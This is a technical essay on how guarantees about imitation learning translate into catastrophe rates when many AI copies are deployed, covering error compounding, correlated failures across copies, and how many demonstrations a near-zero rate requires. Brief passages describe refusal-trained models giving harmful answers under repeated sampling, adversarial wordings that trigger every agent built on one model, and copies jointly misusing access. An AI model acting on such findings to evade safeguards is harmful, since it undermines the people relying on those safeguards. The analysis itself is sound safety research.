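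Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, note that the problem is common in robotics because robots and people have different senses and bodies. Since the learner must then make some mistakes, they argue that it needs to interact with the environment to choose which ones.

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) tested how imitation error changes with the horizon. It trained experts that saw the full state of the simulation on three tasks, a walker, a dog and a humanoid. The imitators saw only a few recent observations, so they often could not tell what the expert was responding to. The horizon ranged from 50 to 450 steps, and the paper rescaled the scores so that longer episodes did not count for more. Behaviour cloning's error still rose strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's rose more weakly. The paper contrasts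 this with earlier experiments by Foster and colleagues, and suggests that misspecification (the failure of realizability) may be a more basic source of horizon dependence than a shortage of recordings.

I find that plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Their imitators output continuous actions and were trained with squared error instead of log loss, and either difference could make errors compound even when the learner can represent the expert.

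They also prove that some misspecification can't be fixed with more recordings or a longer memory. Suppose a sensor gives a misleading reading with probability δ, and the true state is reshuffled at random between steps, so that earlier readings don't help. If the expert sees the true state and has a different action for each one, every imitator that relies on the sensor has a total variation distance from the expert of order δT, until that distance nears 1.

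### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The results so far work best when actions come from a list, but a steering angle is continuous. If a demonstrator always turns the wheel by exactly 2.000 degrees in some situation and the imitator always turns it by 2.001, the total variation between them is 1 and the squared Hellinger distance is 2. These are the largest possible values, because here both distances depend only on whether the actions differ, not on how much. A guarantee of 10⁻⁵ in either distance is then impossible. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) make this point about the earlier theorems.

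One could instead measure the size of the error, but this has a different problem. A small deviation slightly changes the next situation, the imitator responds to that change, and the deviation may grow. If it grows by 1% per step, a deviation of a thousandth of a millimetre becomes two centimetres after 1,000 steps and about 440 metres after 2,000.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such exponential growth can be unavoidable even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In their proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems and can't tell from the recordings which one it is. Each system has its own expert, whose corrections keep that system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate either expert poorly. So any smooth, predictable policy that imitates well on the recorded situations makes at least one of the systems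 unstable. In a simulation of a system built this way, policies that did nothing or acted at random did worse than the trained imitators at first, but better than all of them by the end.

The theorem covers only imitators that are smooth, respond only to the current state, and have at most a fixed amount of random noise. Robots often use policies outside this class. Some use action chunking, which means planning a short run of actions and carrying it out without observing the state again. Others are diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise and whose randomness can depend on the state. Both did better than ordinary cloning in the simulation. Ordinary cloning also avoids exponential error growth if the recorded trajectories are spread out enough to show how the expert corrects deviations. If the system itself is unstable, though, no method that learns only from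 recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

Another remedy is to put the actions back on a list by rounding them. Robot models that borrow the architecture of language models do this, since they produce one symbol at a time. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, bound the resulting loss. Let ε_q be the average rounding error. If disturbances die out exponentially, and if the policies give similar action probabilities in similar situations, then the imitator's total reward over T steps falls short of the expert's by at most about

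$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\eta)}{n}}+T^{2}\varepsilon_q$$

with constants left out. More recordings shrink the first term but not the second. As in Ross and Bagnell's bound, one of the factors of T in the second term appears only because an imitator that goes astray can lose reward at every remaining step. Growth with the square is a great improvement on exponential growth, but the conditions are necessary. Cao and Xie give an example in which a learned rounding scheme has a tiny average error on the expert's trajectories, the system is stable, and the imitator still loses a fixed share of the reward at every step, even with unlimited recordings. Rounding to evenly spaced values is safer than a learned scheme.

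Neither analysis directly bounds the probability of a catastrophe. Both assume that the cost or reward changes gradually with position, but at a cliff it jumps at the edge. One can instead score the danger on a ramp that rises from 0 a metre from the edge to 1 at the edge. The expected total of this score is at least the probability of going over, so an upper bound on it also bounds that probability. But the demonstrator's expected total, which replaces q in the bound, now includes every step within a metre of the edge. Even if the demonstrator goes over only once in a billion trips, this total may be thousands of times higher than that probability.

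How much errors compound in a real robot has to be measured, and the best recent test suggests they compound less than many engineers have assumed. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines why action chunking, or carrying out several actions before looking again, helps. The usual explanation is that it gives errors fewer chances to compound. In one simulated task, a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into place. With 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert that had no memory, the best policy carried out four actions before looking again, as the usual explanation predicts. With 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the amount of data had only a modest effect on the best number of actions, while changing the expert had a larger one. When the expert paused for a hidden number of steps or repeated a movement a hidden number of times, policies that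 saw only the last two images did best with longer runs of actions. With shorter runs, they often lined up the leg again and again without inserting it.

That failure is also misspecification, because a policy with two images of memory can't represent a person who is counting. With 1,000 demonstrations and a memory of 12 to 20 images, the robot succeeded in 93.2% of attempts when it looked again after every few actions, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory policy. These failures happen several times in a hundred attempts, so the success rates are weak evidence of whether errors compound in the same way on the path to a one-in-a-billion event.

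### A language model's loss per token

Language models choose from a list of word fragments called tokens and train on log loss, so the chain rule applies to them directly, with text length as the horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues note that realizability is doubtful here, because a model of limited capacity has to represent something as complicated as all the text on the internet.

A developer who knows the average loss per token still doesn't know the forward KL per token. The loss is the sum of two parts:

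$$\text{loss per token}=\text{entropy of human text per token}+\text{forward KL per token}$$

The entropy is the part that remains even for a perfect imitator, because human writing isn't fully predictable. We could compute it in the amber light example because we knew that the driver stops nine times in ten. Nobody knows the probabilities for human text. A given page of context usually occurs only once, so we can't count how often each continuation follows it.

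Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats per token. If the entropy is 1.9, the forward KL is 0.1 nats per token, or 100 nats over a 1,000-token document. If the entropy is 1.99999, the forward KL is 10⁻⁵ nats per token, or 0.01 nats over the document. The loss is the same in both cases, but the upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe is indistinguishable from 1 in the first and 0.00995 in the second.

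Comparing two models' losses on the same text gives a lower limit on the worse model's excess. The text's entropy contributes equally to both losses, so the difference between the losses is the difference between the forward KLs. If an older model averages 2.00 nats per token and its successor averages 1.95, the older model's forward KL is at least 0.05 nats per token, or 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. The successor's own excess remains unknown. One can estimate it by extrapolating the losses of ever larger models to the level where they would flatten out, but an error of 0.01 nats per token in the extrapolation becomes 10 nats over a 1,000-token document.

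Bounding p at 1% for a 1,000-token document requires an excess of about 10⁻⁵ nats per token. Even bounding it at 50% requires an excess below 0.0007. For a million tokens, which an AI agent could produce in a long task, the same bounds require excesses a thousand times smaller.

The measurement is much easier when the demonstrator is a model, as when a developer trains a small model to copy a large one. The large model's probabilities are available at every token, so the developer can sample texts from it and compute the forward KL directly. This does not measure the distance from the original human demonstrators.

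A large forward KL can also come from something harmless. Suppose a person ends an email with a ten-digit phone number that the model can't know. The person types the correct digits with near certainty, while the model gives all ten possible digits equal probability at each step, so each digit adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The whole number adds 23 nats, which already puts the limit on p within one part in ten billion of 1. The model could still be less likely than the person to write something catastrophic, but we can't tell this from the forward KL of the whole document, because the chain rule adds the nats from the phone number to the nats from everything else.

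## Scale up to many copies and long deployments

So far, the limits on the imitator rate p apply to a single episode. The running example has a billion episodes a year, about as many as 500,000 people would complete if each did 2,000.

### Expected number and chance of at least one

If each of N episodes has probability p of catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is Np. This holds however the episodes are related, because expected values always add up. The chance of at least one catastrophe does depend on how they are related. If they are independent, all N end safely with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

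$$\Pr(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

The expected number of harmful outputs, Np, is close to the probability of at least one only when Np is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They correctly put the average at one harmful output a day, but their formula also puts the chance of at least one in a day at about 1, when it is 63%.

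In the running example, a perfect imitator causes catastrophes at the human rate of 10⁻⁹, so the expected number is one a year and the chance of at least one in a year is 63%. These are the same numbers as before, but for a year instead of a day. The table compares this imitator with ones whose error is guaranteed to be at most 0.01 per episode.

| Guarantee | Limit on p | Expected catastrophes a year, at most | Expected catastrophes a day, at most |
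|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 0.003 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 | 0.003 |
| Chi-squared | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,200 | 9 |
| Reverse KL | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 795,000 | 2,200 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 10 million | 27,000 |

No operator would let a system run for a year while it caused a disaster every three seconds, so the last column is more realistic for an operator who needs a day to notice and shut everything down. Shutting down does not help if the first catastrophe is unrecoverable.

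Angell and colleagues also show this effect in real models. They gave 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to get people's banking details, to five small models that developers had trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most predictable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its false alarms also accumulate over 10,000 answers, so the true shares may be somewhat lower.

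### The limit that the human rate sets

For the yearly chance of a catastrophe to be 1%, p has to be about 10⁻¹¹, a hundredth of the human rate q. No imitation guarantee can establish that, even with more recordings or a sharper theorem. An imitator identical to its demonstrator has zero error by every measure and still has p = q, so an upper bound on p that follows from a small error can't be lower than q.

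With q = 10⁻⁹, a perfect imitator reaches a 1% chance of at least one catastrophic action after ten million episodes, which is a year's work for 5,000 people. Airline pilots deliberately crash roughly six times per billion flights, so a perfect imitator of them would reach a 1% chance of a deliberate crash after 1.7 million flights, or about 16 days of the world's airline traffic.

If people did the same billion episodes instead of the fleet, they would also cause one catastrophe a year on average. The fleet adds to that number when it does work that nobody did before, which is likely if copies are cheap to run.

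Risk adds up over years in the same way as over copies. Over ten years the perfect imitator's expected number of catastrophes is ten, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. Even a fleet with a 1% chance each year has a 9.6% chance over a decade and a 63% chance over a century. To keep the total small forever, the yearly chance has to keep falling towards zero. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would stay below 2%. Getting more accurate with experience isn't enough for an imitator, because its yearly chance only falls towards the demonstrator's 63%.

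### How many episodes a real system runs

A billion episodes a year is a modest figure for a popular AI system. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about 900 billion a year, from a little over 700 million weekly users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, who would send about 1.6 trillion messages a year at the same rate per user. The total is probably higher, since OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that people send roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

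Google's scale appears even larger. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API processes nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. If each token counts as one step, this would be about 17 trillion episodes of 1,000 steps a year. But the token count probably includes text that customers send in, which is not an action of the model.

Most chat messages offer no opportunity for a disaster, so the human rate per message would be far below 10⁻⁹ for most of the events people worry about. Agents that run programs and move money are closer to the running example. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that with more than a billion users running agents, a failure probability of one in a billion could still produce many failures. Suppose a billion users each ran one 1,000-step episode a day. A perfect imitator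 with q = 10⁻⁹ would cause one catastrophe a day on average, and limiting the chance of any catastrophe in a year to 1% would require p to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

### One training run behind every copy

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one catastrophe assumes independent episodes, but copies of a model share every flaw it picked up in training. The log-loss theorem in the previous section holds with probability at least 1 − η, where η is the chance that the recordings were misleading. If the recordings were misleading, every copy has the same bad policy.

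Suppose that training has a 99% chance of producing a perfect imitator and a 1% chance of producing one that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its episodes. A fleet of copies of the resulting model would cause about 100,000 catastrophes a year in expectation, the same as 500,000 human employees who each independently have a 1% chance of being just as dangerous. About 5,000 of the employees would be dangerous, so their total would be close to 100,000 every year. The fleet would have a 99% chance of an ordinary year and a 1% chance of ten million catastrophes.

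*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this contrast in terms of investment portfolios. When each agent runs its own model, a fault stays local and averages out as the number of agents grows, but a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once, so adding agents doesn't dilute it. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and its argument doesn't depend on them.

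A shared policy has advantages too. The operator runs the risk η once per training run rather than once per episode, so an operator who trains one model a year needs η to be well below 1%, not below 10⁻¹¹. Lowering η has little effect on the theorem's bound because η appears only inside a logarithm. A flaw that shows up in 1% of episodes has a 99.996% chance of showing up at least once in a test of 1,000 episodes, and one repair would fix every copy. The more worrying flaws are those that appear only in situations missing from the tests and recordings.

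Many copies may encounter such a situation at the same time. Suppose that, in one year out of a hundred, a faulty software update puts 100 copies in the same strange position and all of them cause a catastrophe. The expected number is still one a year, and p is still 10⁻⁹, but the yearly chance of any catastrophe is 1%, instead of the 63% it would be if failures were independent. So the fleet meets the 1% target, although each episode is no safer. Whether this is an improvement depends on the disaster. A hundred catastrophes at once may overwhelm the emergency services, and there is no chance to learn from the first before the second.

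### Disasters that need several actors

Many safeguards fail only if several people misbehave together. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if all five operators on a shift misuse their access, and each does so with probability 10⁻³. If they act independently, the probability of a catastrophe on any one shift is 10⁻¹⁵. With a billion shifts a year, that is one catastrophe every million years on average.

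Now put five copies of an imitator in the five seats. They see the same instructions and the same alarms, so they all face the same situation s. Let a(s) be the probability that a copy misuses its access in that situation. If the copies make their random choices separately, then

$$\Pr(\text{one copy})=\mathbb{E}\left[a(s)\right],\qquad \Pr(\text{all five})=\mathbb{E}\left[a(s)^5\right]$$

where the averages run over situations. Raising a(s) to the fifth power gives great weight to the few situations in which a copy is likely to go wrong. In the table, a copy misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger.

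| How often the trigger appears | Chance that a copy acts on it | Rate for one copy | Rate for all five | Expected catastrophes in a billion shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every shift | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000001 |
| 1 shift in 10 | 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 |
| 1 shift in 100 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 1 shift in 1,000 | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1 million |

Anyone who measured only how often single copies misbehave would see the same 10⁻³ in every row.

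The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ makes people look safer than they are, though, because it treats the five operators as independent. Operators talk to one another, and they can all receive the same bad order. If one shift in a thousand had a ringleader, and the ringleader managed to recruit the other four one time in a thousand, the rate would be 10⁻⁶. The comparison should use the rate for five real people working together. Still, people differ in temperament and background, so a temptation that works on one often fails on another, while copies have no such differences unless somebody introduces them.

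### Why a guarantee for each copy doesn't cover the group

Suppose each copy imitates its operator perfectly, but all five use the same random seed and see the same inputs, so they make identical choices. Individually, each copy has zero total variation distance and zero KL divergence from its operator, and its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 for every trajectory. Yet all five misuse their access together with probability 10⁻³, a trillion times the rate for independent people. If we know only the five individual rates, the tightest upper bound on the probability of joint misuse is the smallest of those rates, which is 10⁻³.

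A guarantee can cover a group of copies if it treats their work as one long trajectory. Five copies taking 1,000 steps each make a trajectory of 5,000 steps, and the demonstrator is then a team of five people. Suppose the copies draw their random numbers separately, and each action is at most 1.00001 times as likely as it would be for the corresponding team member after the same events. The combined factor is at most 1.00001⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.05, so any disaster, including one that requires all five copies, is at most about 5% more likely than with the human team. But this requires the developer to know how people behave in teams, and recordings of people working alone don't show how teammates' choices are related.

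*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes combining the answers of many agents to get reliable software, has a formula for one kind of dependence. With probability ρ all the agents share a single outcome, and otherwise they are independent. Here ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. If the disaster needs five failures, the formula becomes

$$\Pr(\text{all five})=(1-\rho)\,p^5+\rho\,p$$

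With p = 10⁻³ and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 10⁻⁴. Even a correlation of one in a million, which no practical experiment could detect, gives 10⁻⁹, a million times the figure for independent errors. The paper also concludes that eleven agents that each err 5% of the time can be extremely reliable even with a correlation of about 0.99, but its own formula gives a failure rate of almost 5% in that case.

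The paper presents the formula as an upper limit for any agents with correlation ρ, but the proof covers only the all-or-nothing pattern. Suppose that in one shift in a million all five copies misbehave, and that in every other shift at most one does. Each copy's rate can still be 10⁻³. Any given pair then misbehaves together once in a million shifts, exactly as often as two independent copies would, so the correlation between any two copies is zero. But all five misbehave together a billion times as often as five independent copies would, so studying copies in pairs can't rule out that outcome.

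### How often language models fail together

Experiments on language models find that copies usually do fail on the same things. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave small models Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591. For averaging, N answers with correlation ρ are worth

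$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so 30 copies are worth 1.10. Thirty different models, by the same formula, would be worth about 1.7. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives the ceiling behind these numbers: more agents cannot remove the part of the error that they all have in common.

Nearly all of this comes from the copies answering the same question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that, after subtracting the average error for each question and each run, the remaining errors of two copies were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. This supports the formula with a(s), in which copies are independent once the situation is fixed. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested for links between a model's errors on different questions. The test detected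 none when each answer was an independent draw, but it did detect them when a whole pass through the questions used one random seed or one set of worked examples in the prompt. An operator who gives thousands of copies the same seed or the same instructions therefore adds a source of joint failure that is easy to overlook.

In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of one model played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Three copies each made a judgement about the same teammate. With Anthropic's Claude models, all three were wrong between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the ratio was 3.5. Part of this excess came from the copies sharing a transcript.

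Models from different developers are less alike, but their errors are still correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set it was 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed the same legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. These percentages measure how often models make the same mistake when they are both wrong, which matters if a disaster requires several systems to do the same wrong thing.

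The same would be true of people if they were as alike as copies are. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared language models with people in games where players choose an action without conferring. When players had no incentive to match or differ, the models' choices were much more alike than people's. The models did far better than people when the game rewarded choosing the same action, and far worse when it rewarded choosing different ones. So if a disaster required five actors to pick the same moment, people would probably have to talk first, and somebody might overhear them, while copies might pick the same moment just by reasoning alike.

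The errors in these experiments are common, so the results are limited evidence about catastrophes. If each copy is wrong with probability e, all three are wrong together with probability at most e, compared with e³ if their errors were independent. Correlation can therefore make a joint error at most 1/e² times more likely. A measured factor of 18.6 is possible only if e is below about 23%. For an action that a copy takes once in a thousand episodes, the factor could be as high as a million.

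The size of the excess depends on how unevenly the risk is spread over situations. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and this kind of unevenness raises the joint rate. If one wording in a hundred brings the probability to 0.1 and the others bring it close to zero, a single copy has a rate of 10⁻³, and five copies that receive the same wording have a joint rate of 10⁻⁷. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that an attacker can search for such a wording, since one adversarial prompt may trigger every agent built on the same model. The average over situations then no longer describes the risk, because the attacker chooses the situation.

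## Work out how many demonstrations a near-zero rate requires

The limits on the imitator rate p have so far started from an assumed error. The log-loss theorem turns that error into something a developer can pay for, the number of recorded episodes. For n recordings, N candidate policies and a chance η that the recordings mislead the learner, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(D,I)\le\frac{2C}{n},\qquad C=\ln\frac{N}{\eta}$$

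C measures how much the recordings have to settle: the more candidates there are, the more evidence it takes to rule out the bad ones. Putting 2C/n into the Hellinger bound on p gives

$$p\le q+2\sqrt{\frac{2Cq}{n}}+\frac{2C}{n}$$

The last term doesn't contain the human rate q, so the bound still allows a rate of 2C/n even if the demonstrator is perfectly safe. The table assumes that C = 100, q = 10⁻⁹, and one person records 2,000 episodes a year.

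| Recorded episodes | Working years of recording | Limit on p | Expected catastrophes in a billion episodes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 10 million |
| 1 million | 500 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 201,000 |
| 1 billion | 500,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 230 |
| 43 billion | 21 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| 200 billion | 100 million | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |

Bringing 2C/n down to the human rate takes 200 billion recordings. The fleet in the running example would need 200 years to run that many episodes, and the recordings would contain about 200 real catastrophes.

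Rare events require fewer recordings. For an event that the demonstrator causes half the time, the possible error in its probability is about the square root of 2C/n, so limiting the error to 0.01 takes two million recordings, compared with 20,000 for a rare event. Limiting it to 10⁻⁹ would take 2 × 10²⁰.

The variance-dependent bound of Foster and colleagues likewise has one term of order √(qC/n) and another of order C/n, with an extra logarithm. The two are about equal when n is C/q, or 100 billion here. With fewer recordings the C/n term dominates, and switching to a safer demonstrator would barely lower the limit. (Their paper also gives a shortcut, p ≤ 2q + h², where h² is the squared Hellinger distance. Its constant is slightly too small, since an imitator with p = 4q has an h² of almost exactly q. The version with 2h² is safe.)

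The √(qC/n) term reflects sampling noise. Suppose a learner copies the frequencies in a million recordings of a technician who causes a catastrophe once in a billion episodes. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the recordings contain no catastrophe and the learner never causes one. In the remaining case, they contain one, and the learner causes a catastrophe once in a million episodes, or 1,000 times a year. Averaged over many training runs, the learner's rate equals the technician's.

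### What goes into C

Higher confidence takes relatively few extra recordings because η appears inside a logarithm. If C is 100 at η = 1%, cutting η to 10⁻⁹ adds 16 to C, which requires 16% more recordings. Cutting η again to 10⁻¹⁸ adds another 21 to C.

The number of recordings required rises with the number of candidates, N. A C of 100 corresponds to learning roughly 144 yes-or-no choices, since each one doubles N and adds ln 2 to C. If a technician's job has 10,000 distinct situations with ten possible actions in each, C is about 23,000, and bringing 2C/n down to 10⁻⁹ takes 4.6 × 10¹³ recordings. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, counting every possible setting gives a C of about 11 billion, and the theorem is vacuous below roughly 22 billion recordings. Networks learn useful behaviour from far fewer recordings, so a realistic guarantee would need a better measure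 of complexity than a count of settings.

C can also grow with the length of the task. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, a small language model learned to close strings of brackets in the correct order. Both its error and their measure of how complex a network the task needed rose with the length of the string.

The simple formula assumes that the candidates include the true policy and that training finds the very best candidate. Foster and colleagues also prove a version without either assumption:

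$$\mathrm{Hel}^2(D,I)\le\frac{6\ln(2N/\eta)}{n}+2\ln\left(1+\chi^2\right)+2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$$

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the demonstrator and the closest candidate, and ε_opt is the gap between the final training loss and the lowest possible one, in nats per recorded episode. For a squared Hellinger distance of 10⁻⁹, training must end within 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per episode of the minimum. Engineers who stop training when the loss levels off cannot know that they are that close. More recordings shrink only the first of the three terms.

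### Why no learner can beat 1/n

A better algorithm can't remove the 1/n term. Consider two chemical plants that look identical. In about one episode out of n, the pressure in a tank spikes, and the technician must pull either a red lever or a blue one. One lever vents the tank and the other ruptures it. The venting lever is red in the first plant and blue in the second. Each plant's technician knows which lever vents the tank and always pulls it, so the human rate of ruptures is zero in both plants.

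Now a learner gets n recordings from one plant without being told which. The chance that none of them contains a pressure spike is

$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{n}\approx\frac1e\approx0.37$$

In that case the recordings look the same whichever plant they come from, so the learner ends up with the same policy for both. If that policy pulls the red lever with probability a, it ruptures the tank with probability 1 − a in the first plant and a in the second. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the plants the learner gets a spike wrong half the time or more, averaged over the sets of recordings that miss it. Spikes come once in n episodes, and therefore, in that plant,

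$$p\ge\frac1n\times0.37\times\frac12\approx\frac{0.18}{n}$$

This p averages over the recordings the learner might have received. A spike rate of about 1/n is the worst case, because the recordings would probably include a more common emergency, and the deployed system would rarely encounter a less common one.

Getting p down to 10⁻⁹ in both plants therefore takes at least 180 million recordings, about a thousandth of the 200 billion that the guarantee requires. Most of this difference comes from C. If the plant has 144 emergencies, each with its own pair of levers and each arising once in n episodes, there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible technicians and C is about 100. The learner's errors add up over the emergencies, so the floor rises to 26/n, and reaching 10⁻⁹ takes at least 26 billion recordings. The guarantee is then within a factor of eight of the best possible.

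The argument holds for every learning method because it depends only on what the recordings contain. But it assumes that the learner must pull one of the levers, so the floor does not apply to a system that hands control back to the technician in an unfamiliar emergency.

### Published lower bounds

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) builds its lower bounds from such rare situations, each with probability 1/(n + 1). Both this paper and the one by Foster and colleagues state their results as lost reward over T steps. The table converts these results to the per-episode probability of a mistake that the demonstrator would never make. S is the number of situations, and constants are left out.

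| Lower bound | What the learner may do | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Rajaraman and colleagues, unknown environment | Act for n episodes and ask the demonstrator at every step | ST/n |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, known environment | Study n recordings and compute exactly what each action leads to | S/n |
| Foster and colleagues, two situations | Act for n episodes and ask the demonstrator at every step | 1/n |
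| Foster and colleagues, limited questions | Act for any number of episodes but ask in only about m of them | 1/m |

The factor of T in the first row appears because the correct action in a situation can change from step to step, so the learner must find ST separate actions. For 1,000-step episodes, this multiplies the floor by a thousand, unless the same policy applies at every step.

Constants matter when calculating how many recordings are needed. In Foster and colleagues' two-situation proof, the dangerous situation arises once in 56n episodes, and the floor is about 0.002/n. The lever argument gives a floor eighty times higher for essentially the same setup, so their theorem is better read as showing that the floor scales as 1/n than as estimating its size.

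The first and third rows show that asking questions doesn't help in the worst case, because a learner can only ask about emergencies that occur. In Rajaraman and colleagues' construction, a learner that does anything other than what the demonstrator would do gets stuck in a state where it learns nothing more. The last row covers a learner that can watch without using up questions and choose when to ask. It still needs about m questions, because any one of m equally likely situations could be the one where the demonstrator does something unusual.

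Foster and colleagues also give a case in which seeking out information helps enormously. Suppose the plant has a training panel with copies of the two levers, which technicians never visit during normal work. A learner that goes to the panel and asks the demonstrator what to do there can tell which plant it is in within a few episodes. A learner that has only recordings still faces the 1/n floor. So does DAgger, which asks for the demonstrator's choices but goes only where the demonstrator would go.

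For robots that round their actions to a fixed list, Cao and Xie prove a lower bound on lost reward of order T(1/n + ε_q), where ε_q is the rounding error. When the demonstrator acts at random, they and Foster and colleagues each prove a much larger bound, of order T/√n. This larger bound requires a reward that varies a lot between episodes, so it doesn't apply to an event that almost never happens.

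### Recordings don't show what people would refuse to do

A technician might work at a control panel with fifty switches and never touch switch 37 or switch 38 in a million recordings. Switch 37 tests a lamp that nobody has needed to test, and switch 38 dumps the coolant and would kill everyone in the building. The technician knows the difference, but it can't be seen in the recordings, because actions that someone would refuse under any circumstances and actions that were never needed are both missing from them.

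Log loss only weakly penalizes actions that nobody takes. If the imitator gives switch 38 a probability of ε at every step, the recorded actions get that much less probability, and the loss rises by about ε nats per step. A million episodes of 1,000 steps contain a billion steps, so with ε = 10⁻⁹ the loss over the whole dataset rises by one nat. If the technician's ordinary choices contribute 0.1 nats per step, the total loss is 100 million nats, and a difference of one nat is indistinguishable from noise. Yet this imitator dumps the coolant in one episode out of a million, or 1,000 times a year.

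Training does not favor any action in situations that no recording contains. As Rajaraman and colleagues point out, it therefore provides no rule for choosing among the policies that copy the recorded actions.

A direct prohibition requires far less data than demonstrations do. One instruction never to touch switch 38 rules out every candidate policy that would touch it, and one question about the levers replaces at least 180 million recordings. Recordings of people sometimes include such instructions. Human text contains safety manuals, warnings and accounts of people refusing orders, so it gives a language model far more information about forbidden actions than a log of switch presses would, although it records a refusal only if someone raised the possibility of the action.

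### Estimating what the recordings missed

The *missing mass* of a sample is the total probability of all the kinds of situation that didn't appear in it. If a million recorded episodes contain no pressure spike, power cut or flood, and these occur in two, three and one out of every ten million episodes respectively, they contribute 6 × 10⁻⁷ to the missing mass.

It may seem impossible to estimate the probability of things that one has never seen, but there is a simple method. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked it out during their wartime efforts to break the German Enigma cipher. It is to count the kinds that appeared exactly once and divide by n. To see why this works, take a kind with probability x. It contributes x to the missing mass if it never appears, which has probability (1 − x)ⁿ. It appears exactly once with probability nx(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. Its expected contributions to the missing mass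 and to the *Good–Turing estimate* are therefore

$$x(1-x)^{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad x(1-x)^{n-1}$$

which are nearly identical for a rare kind. If 2,000 kinds of situation appear exactly once in a million recordings, about 0.2% of future episodes will bring a situation of a kind that nobody recorded. That is two million episodes a year for the fleet.

The Good–Turing estimate isn't precise enough to certify a near-zero rate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that its mean squared error with n recordings is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for the least favourable distribution, and that no estimator can guarantee less than 0.25/n. With a million recordings, the typical error can be as large as 0.08 percentage points, and no method can guarantee a typical error below 0.05 points. The estimate also moves in steps of 1/n and is zero if no situation appears exactly once. But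 a situation that arises once in a million episodes has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million recordings.

Rajaraman and colleagues bound the missing mass in advance. If each episode presents one of S kinds of situation, the expected missing mass after n recordings is at most 4S/(9n), however likely each kind is. For 10,000 kinds and a million recordings, this bound is 0.44%, and with 99% confidence the missing mass is below 0.58%.

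For catastrophes, only dangerous situations matter. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses a version of the estimate that counts only "interesting" items seen exactly once, to judge how likely each of several data sources is to supply a new one. Suppose three kinds of dangerous situation appear exactly once in a million recordings. The estimate is then 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the fleet would meet about 3,000 dangerous situations of unrecorded kinds each year. To cause at most one catastrophe a year in them, the imitator must generalize well enough to handle all but one in 3,000 correctly without having seen an example of any of those kinds.

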